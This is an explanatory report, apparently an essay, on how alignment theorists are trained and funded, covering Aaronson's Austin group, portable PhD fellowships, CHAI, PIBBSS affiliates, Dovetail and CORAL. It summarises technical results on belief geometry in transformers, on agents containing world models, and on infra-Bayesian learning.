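Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, started the newest group in 2025 after two years on leave at OpenAI. Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $1.65 million over three years for the work. Aaronson reported in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that the group was starting with two doctoral students and several undergraduates. By December 2025 it was recruiting more doctoral students, along with postdocs for two-year posts from autumn 2026.

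The grant is shorter than a doctorate. A student who joined in autumn 2026 would be only about two years into the degree when the grant ends. American computer science departments usually cover such gaps with paid teaching, so the student would probably keep an income but lose research time.

One of the group's results began with a question from Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley. The question concerns neural networks that turn a string of bits into a list of numbers. If such a network's weights are random, some input will almost certainly produce a list with no positive number. Christiano conjectured that whenever a network has no such input, there is a short piece of evidence that lets a checker tell it from a random network with, say, 99% confidence. If he is right, people who try to explain networks from their weights have some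 reason for hope. Aaronson is sceptical and suspects that a network could lack such an input for no reason anyone could find.

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes a preliminary result with John Dunbar, an undergraduate. Some random networks give almost the same output whatever the input, which makes Christiano's question pointless for them. Whether this happens depends on the activation function, the simple operation that each artificial neuron applies to its input. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, in networks exponentially wider than they are deep, outputs for different inputs become uncorrelated exactly when the activation function averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a positive average, so it meets this condition only if the right constant is subtracted from it.

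That is a good problem for a beginner because it has a definite answer and matters to a larger question. Aaronson has trouble finding enough problems like it. The group invites alignment researchers to bring it problems, as clients would to a consulting firm. After several years in the field, Aaronson still had no systematic account of what theorists could contribute.

### Grants that follow the student

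The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, has offered five-year PhD fellowships since 2022 with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. At American, British and Canadian universities, the fellowships pay tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 for research expenses. Professors interested in alignment but without a grant for it can therefore take on a student at little cost. The fellowships are open to both theoretical and experimental work.

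The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, which began in 2025, is much less generous to most of its fellows. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* names 14 people chosen from 240 applicants. All 14 get budgets for conferences and computing, and travel money for the foundation's events. Only the "Scholars", who ranked in the top 1% of applicants (which would be two or three people), also get up to $40,000 a year for living costs, for up to three years. The rest must already have a funded doctoral place, and at least four of the 14 had not yet started a doctorate when the foundation announced the awards.

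Theorists are a minority among the Cooperative AI PhD Fellows too. Michelle Si at Harvard works on formal accounts of consensus building, and Kiriaki Fragkia at Carnegie Mellon works on learning theory and algorithmic game theory. Three or four others combine theory with experiments. The fellowship does fund students at the centres. Emanuel Tewolde of FOCAL was in the first cohort, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, and Karim Abdel Sadek, who started at CHAI in 2025, is also a fellow.

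### Too few supervisors

A grant only helps a student who can find a supervisor, and supervisors are scarce even at Berkeley. Twelve of the 20 students on CHAI's list name an adviser, and 11 of them name Russell. Five of the seven research fellows also work with him, and he can't give all 16 people many hours each.

At CHAI, five of Russell's 11 students have a second adviser from a neighbouring field, such as Claire Tomlin in control theory or Nika Haghtalab in learning theory. Students and postdocs supervise the interns. Sharing supervision this way is sensible, but a beginner may end up depending on someone with only a few more years of experience.

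Professors can also move into the subject from other fields. Aaronson spent about 25 years on quantum computing before following a former student, Christiano, into AI safety. A supervisor with this background can check a proof in complexity theory, but may be learning alongside the student whether the theorem matters for alignment. Students at Austin have other people to ask, since the university's AI and Human Objectives Initiative (AHOI) lists four philosophers alongside Aaronson.

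More academics would like to join them. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's six-week programme in late 2025, *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, started from the observation that many mathematicians want to contribute but lack a clear way in. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for its first round of alignment grants. The applications cover every kind of alignment research, so they are evidence of wide interest in the subject but not of many available theory supervisors.

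The strongest argument for the centres is that they train supervisors. Three of CHAI's former doctoral students are professors, at MIT, Stanford and Princeton, and two former postdocs teach at Oregon State University and the University of Southern California. Dorsa Sadigh began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2012 and became a professor at Stanford. Erdem Biyik finished a doctorate there under Sadigh in 2022, then did a postdoc at Berkeley and became a professor too. But it took ten years from the start of Sadigh's doctorate to the end of Biyik's, and both work largely on robots.

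AI companies compete with universities for researchers who could supervise PhD students. Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in July 2026 and announced a move from the University of Toronto to OpenAI to work on AI safety. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, Tsimerman thinks the best place for that work is inside an AI laboratory.

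### What employers reward

A student who spends three years on one theorem may compete for jobs against people who have published an experiment every few months. If employers count papers, doctoral programmes will push students away from theoretical work that takes years, however long the funding lasts.

The careers of CHAI's graduates give this objection some support. Of the 15 former doctoral students on its alumni list, three are professors, five work at large AI developers (two each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, one at Meta) and five work at AI safety organisations. One works at the self-driving car company Cruise and one runs a company. Few of these jobs are mainly about theory. Some students take such jobs before they graduate, as Lawrence Chan did at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The students may simply have preferred such work, so the list can't show how much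 hiring committees influenced their choices.

FOCAL's best-documented graduate, Caspar Oesterheld, made a similar move. The Future of Life Institute's *Caspar Oesterheld* lists him in its class of 2023. He published on decision theory, including problems where someone has predicted the agent's choice in advance. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, he now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on improving how models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify. The job is more experimental than his thesis but draws on the same training. Aaronson's group is too young to have a comparable record.

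Theorists at these centres have two replies. Ben Plaut, a research fellow at CHAI, looks for safety methods that have a theoretical basis and can also be tested on current systems, which yields publishable results along the way. Aaronson agrees that recent progress in alignment has been "almost entirely empirical", but argues that methods that merely happen to work may fail against a far more capable system. Plaut's approach addresses the career problem better, but it excludes questions that can't be tested on current systems. Aaronson's argument supports funding theory but does little to help a graduate find a job.

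Such graduates used to be able to turn to theoretical computer science, where departments hire people for proving theorems. That option is less secure now that AI systems prove many theorems. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic cites the falling value of academic papers as one reason for not taking a postdoc after a doctorate in the field.

The marks below for portable grants cover only the grant, not the university where the student uses it. A student who holds one at a good department gets the benefits marked in both columns.

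| Condition | The three centres | Mark | Portable grants | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure years | Departmental support, with stays of four to seven years at CHAI | Restored | Five years from the Future of Life Institute, but living costs for only a few Cooperative AI fellows | Partly restored |
| Close supervision | Named advisers, some with many students | Partly restored | The student has to find a supervisor | Absent |
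| Taught foundations | Graduate courses in computer science | Restored | Left to the university | Absent |
| Problems of suitable size | Some good ones, such as the off-switch game, but a shortage at Austin | Partly restored | Applicants propose their own | Absent |
| Expert checking | Advisers, examiners and referees, with philosophers nearby | Restored | Left to the university | Absent |
| Peers | Large departments, but few alignment theorists in each | Partly restored | Occasional events with other fellows | Partly restored |
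| Credential with a next post | A doctorate and a strong employment record, but no assured post in theory | Partly restored | A competitive award, but no degree | Partly restored |

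## The PIBBSS affiliate programme, 2022 to 2026

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded the non-profit Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) in 2021. It is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. The founders hoped that what scientists know about brains, ant colonies and other natural systems would carry over to AI. PIBBSS has looked mainly for neuroscientists, physicists, philosophers and others who want to apply their training to AI and are further into their careers than doctoral grant recipients.

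PIBBSS began in 2022 with a three-month summer fellowship that pairs researchers with mentors from the alignment field. *Retrospective*, by Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, describes the 2023 round, which had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Fellows joined reading groups on AI risk, wrote three progress reports and spent the second half of the summer together in an office in Prague. The typical fellow was finishing a doctorate or had recently finished one.

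Some of the projects were pure theory. Martín Soto, whose mentor was Demski, looked for a decision procedure that sticks to the plan it would have chosen before learning anything, even about mathematics. The algorithm Soto found had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones.

### From three months to six

In late 2023 PIBBSS added the affiliateship, a paid post for researchers with their own agendas. PIBBSS thought researchers could do more valuable work over a longer period than in a single summer. It hoped to become "a serious long-term home" for people whose research would take a year or more, and mentioned permanent positions.

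PIBBSS offered affiliates $5,000 a month for six months, then reviewed them for an extension to 12 months or more. Only exceptional candidates could get 12 months at the start. PIBBSS planned to hire between two and six people over the first half-year. Each affiliate would have a contact at PIBBSS, usually with a call every two weeks, and would attend a research retreat and submit a progress report every quarter. Affiliates could live anywhere and could ask for office space, computing resources and money for conferences.

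The guaranteed term was therefore six months, compared with three to four years for a British doctorate. The monthly pay was well above the UKRI minimum of about £1,800 for a British doctoral student, but the student's funding lasts long enough to plan a thesis around.

In an early appeal, PIBBSS estimated that another affiliate would cost $35,000 for six months, including $30,000 in salary at the standard rate. PIBBSS was then choosing its first four to six affiliates and wanted to make at least two more offers, but lacked the money. In a 2024 appeal on Manifund, it raised the six-month figure to about $50,000. At that rate, three and a half years would cost about $350,000 per person.

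PIBBSS could not promise that. The largest budget in its Manifund appeal covered only 24 months of its operations, and the smallest covered 12. As of January 2025, it planned to use extra donations to fund more summer fellows first, then more affiliates.

### Who the affiliates were

The first affiliates started around January 2024, and PIBBSS had six later that year. It does not appear to have published how long each of them stayed, so outsiders can't tell how often it extended six-month affiliations to twelve.

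The best-documented affiliates were experienced researchers. Adam Shai had a doctorate from Caltech and had worked in neuroscience for more than a decade, most recently at Stanford. Fernando Rosas, a lecturer at the University of Sussex, had published more than 125 journal articles and attended a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024 before becoming an affiliate.

Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 fellow, worked with a researcher named Dombrowski on an information-theoretic study of lying in language models. They started and finished it during the first affiliate cohort, and a workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it. Another former affiliate, Clem, led the 2024 summer fellowship.

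By March 2026 the programme was no longer actively enrolling people, though researchers could submit a general application in case it expanded. PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* page listed higher pay than before, at $6,000 to $10,000 a month, but the initial term was still only six months. The summer fellowship continued, and PrincInt also ran a six-week residency in London with Iliad, another organisation in the field.

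### Finding beliefs inside a neural network

The affiliateship's best-known result concerns what language models learn from being trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way learns only surface statistics or also something about the world that produced the text. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) made the question precise with computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction.

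One of their examples is a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer knows these rules but starts watching at an unknown moment, so they give each of the three positions a probability of one third. Suppose the machine prints a 1. It always does so at the second position, but only half the time at the random one. The observer should now think there is a two-thirds chance that the next bit is random and a one-third chance that it is the fixed 0. If another 1 follows, it must be the random bit, and from then on the observer knows the machine's position.

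The same updating works for any process with hidden states. Write the observer's belief as a list η of probabilities, one per hidden state. For each symbol x, let Tₓ be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, when in state i, prints x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the observer's new belief is

η′ = ηTₓ / s

where s is the sum of the entries of ηTₓ, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

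A good predictor has to keep track of this whole belief, not only a forecast of the next symbol, because different beliefs can give the same forecast now and different forecasts later. An observer of the 0-1-random machine gives the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0 before seeing anything, and again after seeing 1 and then 0. If the next symbol is 1 in both cases, an observer who has seen only that 1 should then expect a 0 with probability two thirds, while one who has seen 1, 0, 1 knows that a random bit is due and should stay at 50%.

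Shai and colleagues therefore predicted that a network trained only to predict the next symbol would still store the full belief. With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. For Mess3, a process with three hidden states that outputs the letters A, B and C, the possible beliefs form an intricate fractal that would be unlikely to appear in a network by chance.

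They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from Mess3. For each position in the text, a transformer carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. In this transformer the list had 64 numbers. For every input, the team recorded these numbers, a, and used the update rule to calculate the correct belief, b. They then used linear regression to find a single matrix W and list c that brought Wa + c as close as possible to b across all inputs. They plotted the resulting values of Wa + c in the triangle and saw the fractal.

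A regression on 64 numbers might produce almost any picture, so they ran several controls. A regression fitted on 20% of the data still gave the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, every point collapsed to the middle of the triangle. The shape also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design alone.

In Mess3, forecasts and beliefs are arranged in much the same way, so the network could have stored only forecasts. The team's other experiment tested this with a process that prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer of that process can hold 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same forecast. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched distances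 between the forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The team could recover the full arrangement of beliefs only by combining all the layers, which fits the theory because the last layer needs only the forecast.

These were toy systems with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The team showed that the beliefs were present but did not test whether the network used them to update from one symbol to the next.

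### How much the affiliateship contributed

Shai did much of this work as an affiliate, but PIBBSS shares the credit with others. Shai wrote in a forum post on the result that a Lightspeed Grant paid for the start of the project, and that co-author Paul Riechers was a scholar for part of the time at MATS, a ten-week mentored research programme in AI safety. MATS lists the paper among its fellows' work. Lucas Teixeira, who directed research at PIBBSS, was also a co-author, and PIBBSS says its engineering help made the experiments better and faster. Ammann thought the case was a good example of what PIBBSS could do, but noted that the ideas were already fairly mature when Shai arrived.

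In the same post, Shai and Riechers announced that they had funding for Simplex, a research organisation they founded in 2024. Shai therefore found a longer-term position, though not at PIBBSS. Simplex had funding from the Astera Institute by August 2025, when Mahalingam (2025) interviewed its founders for Astera in *Understanding intelligence*.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues soon followed up by studying how a network might update its beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, they found that transformers form intermediate fractals closely related to, but different from, the ideal ones. They traced these fractals to a form of belief updating that fits the limits of the transformer's design. Mateusz Piotrowski ran most of the experiments with Shai as mentor, according to the contributions listed in *Constrained belief updates explain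 geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025). Shai was therefore supervising newcomers soon after the affiliateship.

Another problem is that a realistic world has far more hidden states than a network has numbers to store them in. If the world consists of separate parts, however, a network can save space by storing a belief about each part. Ten unrelated parts with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but ten separate beliefs take only 30 numbers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), which Shai and Riechers wrote with Rosas and others, reports that transformers do learn to represent the parts separately.

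*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to two agents that respond to each other. It proves that if an observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent through every update. Transformers trained on such interactions developed separate representations of the two beliefs.

There is much less evidence from full-sized language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for these shapes in large pretrained models, where nobody can calculate the correct beliefs in advance. A triangle may appear by accident when several features of the model cover different parts of one variable. Only one cluster of features had support for the belief interpretation from both prediction and direct intervention on the model. The theory has passed hard tests in small networks, but researchers don't yet know how much it explains about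 the models people use.

### Theory that can be tested in months

Few alignment theorists could have got an answer this quickly. The first affiliates started around January 2024, Shai's post appeared in April, and the team presented the paper in December at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. Nobody could run a similar test of logical induction's long-run guarantees. But the months at PIBBSS were only the last stage of a longer effort. Physicists had published the central theorems on optimal prediction more than twenty years earlier, so Shai's team could derive a prediction from finished mathematics.

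PIBBSS's leaders had come to favour this kind of project. Ammann explained why in a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS, who had given $25,000. Ammann was not entirely happy with the concrete research results of PIBBSS's first two years, and had watched several intriguing theories lead nowhere because nothing forced their authors to make testable claims. Teixeira likewise preferred quick experiments on current systems to the older route from philosophy through mathematics to engineering, and this preference shaped the first group of affiliates.

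Kidd worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream research on the insides of neural networks, and wanted it to remain a home for "weird ideas". Teixeira replied that PIBBSS was still looking for new concepts, and that after MIRI's change of strategy there was a case for hosting some work that couldn't be tested quickly. Kidd's worry seems justified for agent foundations. A six-month post with a review at the end suits a question like Shai's, but someone studying how an agent can safely modify itself might have had little to show after six months, even if the research was going well.

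MATS has better records of what people finish in a few months. Its 2024 extension gave 36 scholars four more months after the main programme, usually with less mentoring and with money they had to raise themselves. According to MATS, about 75% published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. The share with a peer-reviewed paper is less clear, because MATS describes its 57% figure in one place as a share of those who published, which would be 43% of all the scholars, and in another as a share of the whole cohort.

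Many scholars had only begun to make progress by the end of the first ten weeks, and some thought the extension was the most valuable part. Their careers afterwards were less secure. Of the 18 who answered a survey about five months later, a third were doing independent research and three had no paid work.

These results are good for such a short time, but they provide little evidence about pure theory. Many of the scholars could use existing software for studying or testing models, and could aim for a conference deadline a month or two away. Kidd thought MATS was too short for people who connect exploratory theory with experiments, and that 12 to 24 months would be ideal. An affiliateship reached 12 months only if PIBBSS extended it.

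### Whether self-direction suits beginners

PIBBSS wanted affiliates who could work "in a highly self-directed fashion". Nešić, who ran its operations, said it chose them mainly for a proven research record and found them through word of mouth and a few small public rounds. The programme suited someone like Shai, who already knew how to choose a problem and mostly needed pay, colleagues and help with the engineering. Shai later called PIBBSS "probably my best research experience so far".

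There is a case for giving beginners the same freedom. Kidd pointed out that MATS chooses scholars to fit the preferences of established mentors, which makes it a poor place to develop an original agenda. A newcomer who has to follow a mentor's programme may never question its assumptions, and a field with so few settled ideas needs people who question them.

But a beginner with an original idea may need more correction than a research manager can provide in a call every two weeks. MATS found that its junior scholars were often unsure how to use the research managers available to them. In its 2023 fellowship, PIBBSS let a handful of fellows work without a mentor, but only if it had good evidence that they could work independently. Ammann and Nešić thought this went well, which supports giving independence to people who have shown they can use it.

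The programme was closer to a short postdoc than to a doctorate. None of the well-documented affiliates was a beginner, so there is no real evidence from the programme that self-direction works for people without research training. The summer fellowship would have given beginners more guidance, but it lasted only half as long.

| Condition | Summer fellowship | Mark | Affiliateship | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
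| Secure years | Three months | Absent | Six months, with a review for more | Partly restored |
| Close supervision | A mentor for most fellows | Partly restored | Calls every two weeks and some engineering help | Partly restored |
| Taught foundations | Reading groups on AI risk | Partly restored | No courses | Absent |
| Problems of suitable size | A project agreed with a mentor | Partly restored | Affiliates brought their own agendas | Absent |
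| Expert checking | Mentors and a final symposium | Partly restored | Colleagues, and referees for some papers | Partly restored |
| Peers | 18 fellows, together for six weeks in 2023 | Partly restored | About six affiliates in different places, with quarterly retreats | Partly restored |
| Credential with a next post | No degree or arranged post | Absent | No degree or arranged post | Absent |

PrincInt has since offered a guaranteed term four times as long as the affiliateship's, but only to people with a doctorate. In early 2026 it was advertising two-year postdocs with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, for research on the mathematics of how neural networks work. The posts paid 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year, according to PrincInt, and came with mentors from mathematics and AI safety.

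## Small agent-foundations groups: Dovetail and CORAL, 2022 to 2026

PIBBSS paid experienced researchers to pursue their own agendas. Most beginners in agent foundations don't have an agenda yet, so two small groups have instead had their leaders train newcomers on the leaders' agendas. Alex Altair started Dovetail, whose members live in several countries and meet online. Vanessa Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Newcomers to these groups get something closer to a doctoral supervisor than PIBBSS's affiliates had, though most positions last only about three months.

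### Dovetail's first four fellows

Altair had already led a project at AI Safety Camp, where the participants spent most of three months learning the background. In September 2024 he advertised a similar but paid fellowship, funded by a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that supports work on catastrophic risks. Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and took three, and someone from the earlier project joined them. He turned down some applicants because their mathematics was too weak, and others because it was so strong that he could not have helped them.

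The group was much more junior than PIBBSS's affiliates. Besides Altair, Dovetail's *Contributors* lists two undergraduates, a master's student and Alfred Harwood, who has a doctorate in physics and became interested in agent foundations in 2024.

The fellows earned $25 an hour and chose their own hours. By mid-February 2025 they had worked about 1,000 hours between them, at a cost of about $24,000. Nobody had written a paper, but the fellows had published four explainers of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. Altair had also built a website and a wiki to set out the agenda.

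Altair's main explanation was lack of time. He thought three months was too short to get a useful result in agent foundations. He had seen three-month projects elsewhere produce papers, but most of those were built around an experiment or had a leader, such as a professor with a laboratory, who had a stock of half-finished ideas to hand out. The fellows also had less time for new research because he had encouraged them to write explainers. His reasons were that few researchers explain their work well and that writing about a subject is a good way to learn it.

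Altair thought his own skill was part of the problem too. He was still teaching himself the graduate mathematics curriculum, and by his own account had not produced a result in three years of research. He knew of others who had produced results in three months. In his favor, a funder had backed him and several people had chosen to spend a lot of their time in his groups, but he had seen others win the same kind of support without deserving it.

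Altair let the fellows choose whatever interested them most, so they worked on four separate projects, which gave them less reason to collaborate. He could not follow the technical details of all four, and the weekly group meetings were mostly check-ins. He later thought some fellows would have been just as happy on related projects, and wished he had asked everyone to present their work a few weeks in.

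Altair had enough money left to keep the same people for about four more months, but more time would fix only some of these problems, since it does not help much if the supervisor can't follow the work. Harwood, who appears to have been one of the four fellows, had become co-leader by the next round. This may have been the first round's most useful outcome, since it doubled the number of supervisors.

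### Six weeks of onboarding

The next rounds had money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dovetail (2025) advertised ten-week places at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year. It treated the ten weeks as a long work trial and planned to extend some places to a year. Altair and Harwood would lead four to six people, with individual check-ins and two to five meetings a week.

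Newcomers needed roughly six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how its ideas applied to the research problems. The first round fits this estimate. If the four fellows split the 1,000 hours equally, each worked about 250 hours, or a little over six full-time weeks, and Altair thought they had spent most of that time getting up to speed.

Six weeks is 60% of a ten-week fellowship, 12% of a year and 3% of a four-year doctorate. That leaves four weeks for research in a ten-week fellowship and 46 in a year-long one, so Dovetail pays about five times as much for the year and gets more than eleven times as much research time. The comparison with a doctorate is a little unfair to universities, because Dovetail expects its fellows to arrive ready for graduate-level mathematics, which many doctoral students spend their first year or two learning.

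ARIA funds research through large programmes, such as Safeguarded AI, and through smaller, separate grants called opportunity seeds. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 seed projects, including CORAL and Dovetail, which appears under Harwood's name. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), each seed is worth between £10,000 and £500,000 and lasts up to two years, which is too short to fund a student through a typical British doctorate.

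Dovetail raised its pay in 2026 to £30 an hour, equivalent to £62,400 a year, but offered it only to people living in the UK (Dovetail, 2026). At that rate, a full-time fellow earned £12,000 in ten weeks, more than half of UKRI's minimum annual stipend for a doctoral student. The positions also became less secure, because the grant required every fellow to finish by mid-August and any extension depended on further funding.

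Dovetail does not appear to have published a list of the people it kept on. Winter Cross, a fellow who gave an end-of-fellowship talk in February 2026, probably got an extension. In September 2026 Cross was still doing research with the group and had published two more posts. One was about when unlimited optimisation leads to catastrophe, though Cross noted that the result does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

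### Why a capable agent must know its world

The strongest result by a Dovetail fellow builds on a theorem from Google DeepMind. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent of any design that can carry out long enough tasks must have learned a model of the world. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs such a model to act well. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it.

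Their environment has a finite number of states and actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent can get from any state to any other, and always sees which state it is in. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

The agent receives a goal, which may have several steps to complete in order. Richens and colleagues call the number of steps the goal's depth. They require the agent to succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, for every goal up to depth n. If δ is 0.2, for example, the agent must succeed at least 80% as often.

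Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut. A researcher who doesn't know this figure lets the robot choose between two buttons. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. When k is 6, blue succeeds 65% of the time, so a perfect robot presses blue. When k is 7, red succeeds 62% of the time, so it presses red. The researcher tries every value of k, sees the robot switch to red at 7, and concludes that the door opens on about seven pushes in ten.

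The robot never reports a probability. But it could not choose correctly for every k without information that amounts to one, and the same method works for every state and action. For an agent that doesn't randomise, the error in the researcher's estimate P̂ of a probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten pushes has a depth of 21, because each push counts as two steps (pushing the door and getting the required outcome) and pressing the button adds one more. For a perfect robot, the bound is then about 14 percentage points, falling to about 1.4 points with 1,000 pushes. An accurate model can be recovered even from an agent that often fails, if it can pursue long enough goals.

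Agents that consider only the immediate outcome are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal that its first action settles and still reveal nothing about the probabilities, so agents need a world model only for tasks with several steps.

They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound guaranteed nothing. But as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n, the average error of the recovered model shrank in proportion to 1/√n, the rate the theorem predicts for agents that meet its conditions. The environments were tiny, but the result suggests that the method does not require a perfectly reliable agent.

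Alignment researchers could use this method to extract a model from a capable system, then use that model to check whether the system's plans are safe. The method needs only the agent's choices, whereas Shai and colleagues had to read a network's internal numbers to find its beliefs. However, the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. An imperfect agent may also have learned nothing about very unlikely events, which safety checks often need to cover.

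### What Dovetail's fellows proved

Dovetail's 2025 advertisement suggested looking for a more plausible set of goals that would give the same theorem. Santiago Cifuentes, who became a fellow that November, found one within about three months. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), Cifuentes points out that the original goals are very complicated when written out in full. The choice about ten pushes becomes a list of all 1,024 possible sequences of openings and failures, each tied to a red or blue button.

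Cifuentes needs goals with only two alternatives. The researcher could ask the robot to choose between the door opening three times in a row and it staying shut on a single push. Three openings have a 34% chance (0.7³) and one failure has a 30% chance, so the robot chooses the openings. Four openings have only a 24% chance, so with that goal the robot chooses the failure. From those two choices alone, the researcher can calculate that the door opens between about 68% and 72% of the time. The error also shrinks faster as the goals get deeper, at a rate of log n / n instead of 1/√n.

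The original theorem covered only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes proved that agents that choose at random must also learn about their world, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is one half because a robot that flips a coin between the red and blue buttons always succeeds at least half as often as the best robot, and its choices reveal nothing. A robot that has to do better must favour the likelier option, and a researcher who can see how strongly it does so can recover the model, though somewhat less accurately.

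The last extension, to agents that can't fully see their surroundings, is weaker than it sounds. It holds even for a robot that cannot tell whether the door has opened, because the goals concern what really happens and the robot can achieve one without knowing it. After pressing a button, the robot can wander at random, since with no time limit it will eventually push the door often enough. It only has to know which option is likelier. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is counterintuitive, that it fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, and that a penalty for slowness might break it too. Most useful tasks have a deadline, so this part of the theorem may not apply to many real agents.

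Cross worked on a question from Altair's agenda, whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. A lookup table can do well in a small world without being built like an agent. It might list the right action for 1,000 situations and give a single default action, such as "turn left", for everything else. As the world grows, nearly all the new situations fall outside the table, so in the long run its total successes can grow no faster than those of a machine that always turns left.

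In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Cross studied policies that run on finite automata, machines that read their input one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. If such a policy's successes grow faster than those of every machine with a single fixed action, it must choose each of at least two actions for infinitely many inputs, so it can't be a lookup table. With a fixed number of states, it can do this only by looping, and its state diagram must contain at least two loops. A loop lets the machine treat an unlimited number of inputs alike, such as all those that end in 0.

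The result infers some structure from behaviour, but not much. Cross accepts that two loops are far from a world model or a search for good plans. The proof also assumes that the policy is a finite automaton. Cross proposes extending the result to Turing machines, or adding assumptions about the environment that would force the policy to contain something more like an agent.

Dovetail scheduled talks by three other fellows in early 2026. Léo Cymbalista introduced computational mechanics, the theory behind Shai's experiments. Margot Stakenborg spoke on world models, and Guillermo Martin on when rewards can represent an agent's preferences. At least two of the first five speakers had new theorems to present, a better record than the first cohort's at a similar point.

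The choice of problem probably explains much of the difference. Cifuentes started from a finished proof with clear assumptions to remove, and could reuse its main argument. A doctoral supervisor would often give a new student such a task. The later fellows may also have arrived with better training, and they had two leaders. Still, the result is good evidence that someone can finish a useful piece of agent foundations in a few months if somebody else has already narrowed the problem enough.

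### CORAL's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's problems take more preparation. Learning theory is the mathematics of how fast a system can learn from experience and how well it can then perform. A typical theorem limits a learner's regret, which is how much less reward it gets than it would have if it had understood its environment from the start. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes the learning-theoretic agenda as extending this mathematics until researchers can analyse the dangers of unaligned agents and prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions.

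Existing theorems often assume that a learner can recover from its mistakes. A program learning to play a video game can lose a thousand times and start again, but an AI system that controls a power station can't learn by trial and error which actions would destroy the station. Kosoy calls such irreversible events traps. A guarantee that doesn't account for traps would be of little use in the cases that worry alignment researchers most.

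Another common assumption is that the learner's list of hypotheses includes the true one. A real agent is too small to hold a complete description of its world, so its list won't include the true hypothesis. Kosoy instead allows hypotheses to be partial descriptions of the world, using what statisticians and philosophers call imprecise probability.

In a hypothetical game, a machine shows a 0 or a 1 each day, and an agent may bet £1 on either digit, winning or losing £1, or not bet. The machine always shows 0 on even days. On odd days the digit depends on something too complicated for the agent to understand. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to assign definite probabilities to the digits on odd days, and if these are badly wrong it may lose a lot of money.

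An agent with imprecise probabilities can use the hypothesis "even days show 0" without assuming anything about odd days. It represents this as the set of all probability distributions in which even days show 0, whatever odd days show. It then picks the policy with the highest average winnings under the worst distribution in the set. It bets on 0 on even days and doesn't bet on odd days, when either bet could lose every time. After 100 days it has won £50.

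Kosoy and Alex Appel, CORAL's other researcher, developed a theory of learning with such sets, which they call infra-Bayesianism. It is one answer to the question of how a mind can reason about a world too large to consider in full. The drawback is that the agent is cautious. If the machine shows 1 on nine odd days in ten, the agent misses those winnings unless it also has a hypothesis describing that pattern and learns to rely on it.

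The approach also helps when agents deal with one another. If two agents try to predict each other, neither can contain a complete model of something as complicated as itself, so neither agent's hypotheses include the truth. Learning theorists call this the grain of truth problem. With imprecise probabilities, a bargaining agent could rely on a partial description such as "the other side never offers less than £3" and still have a guarantee.

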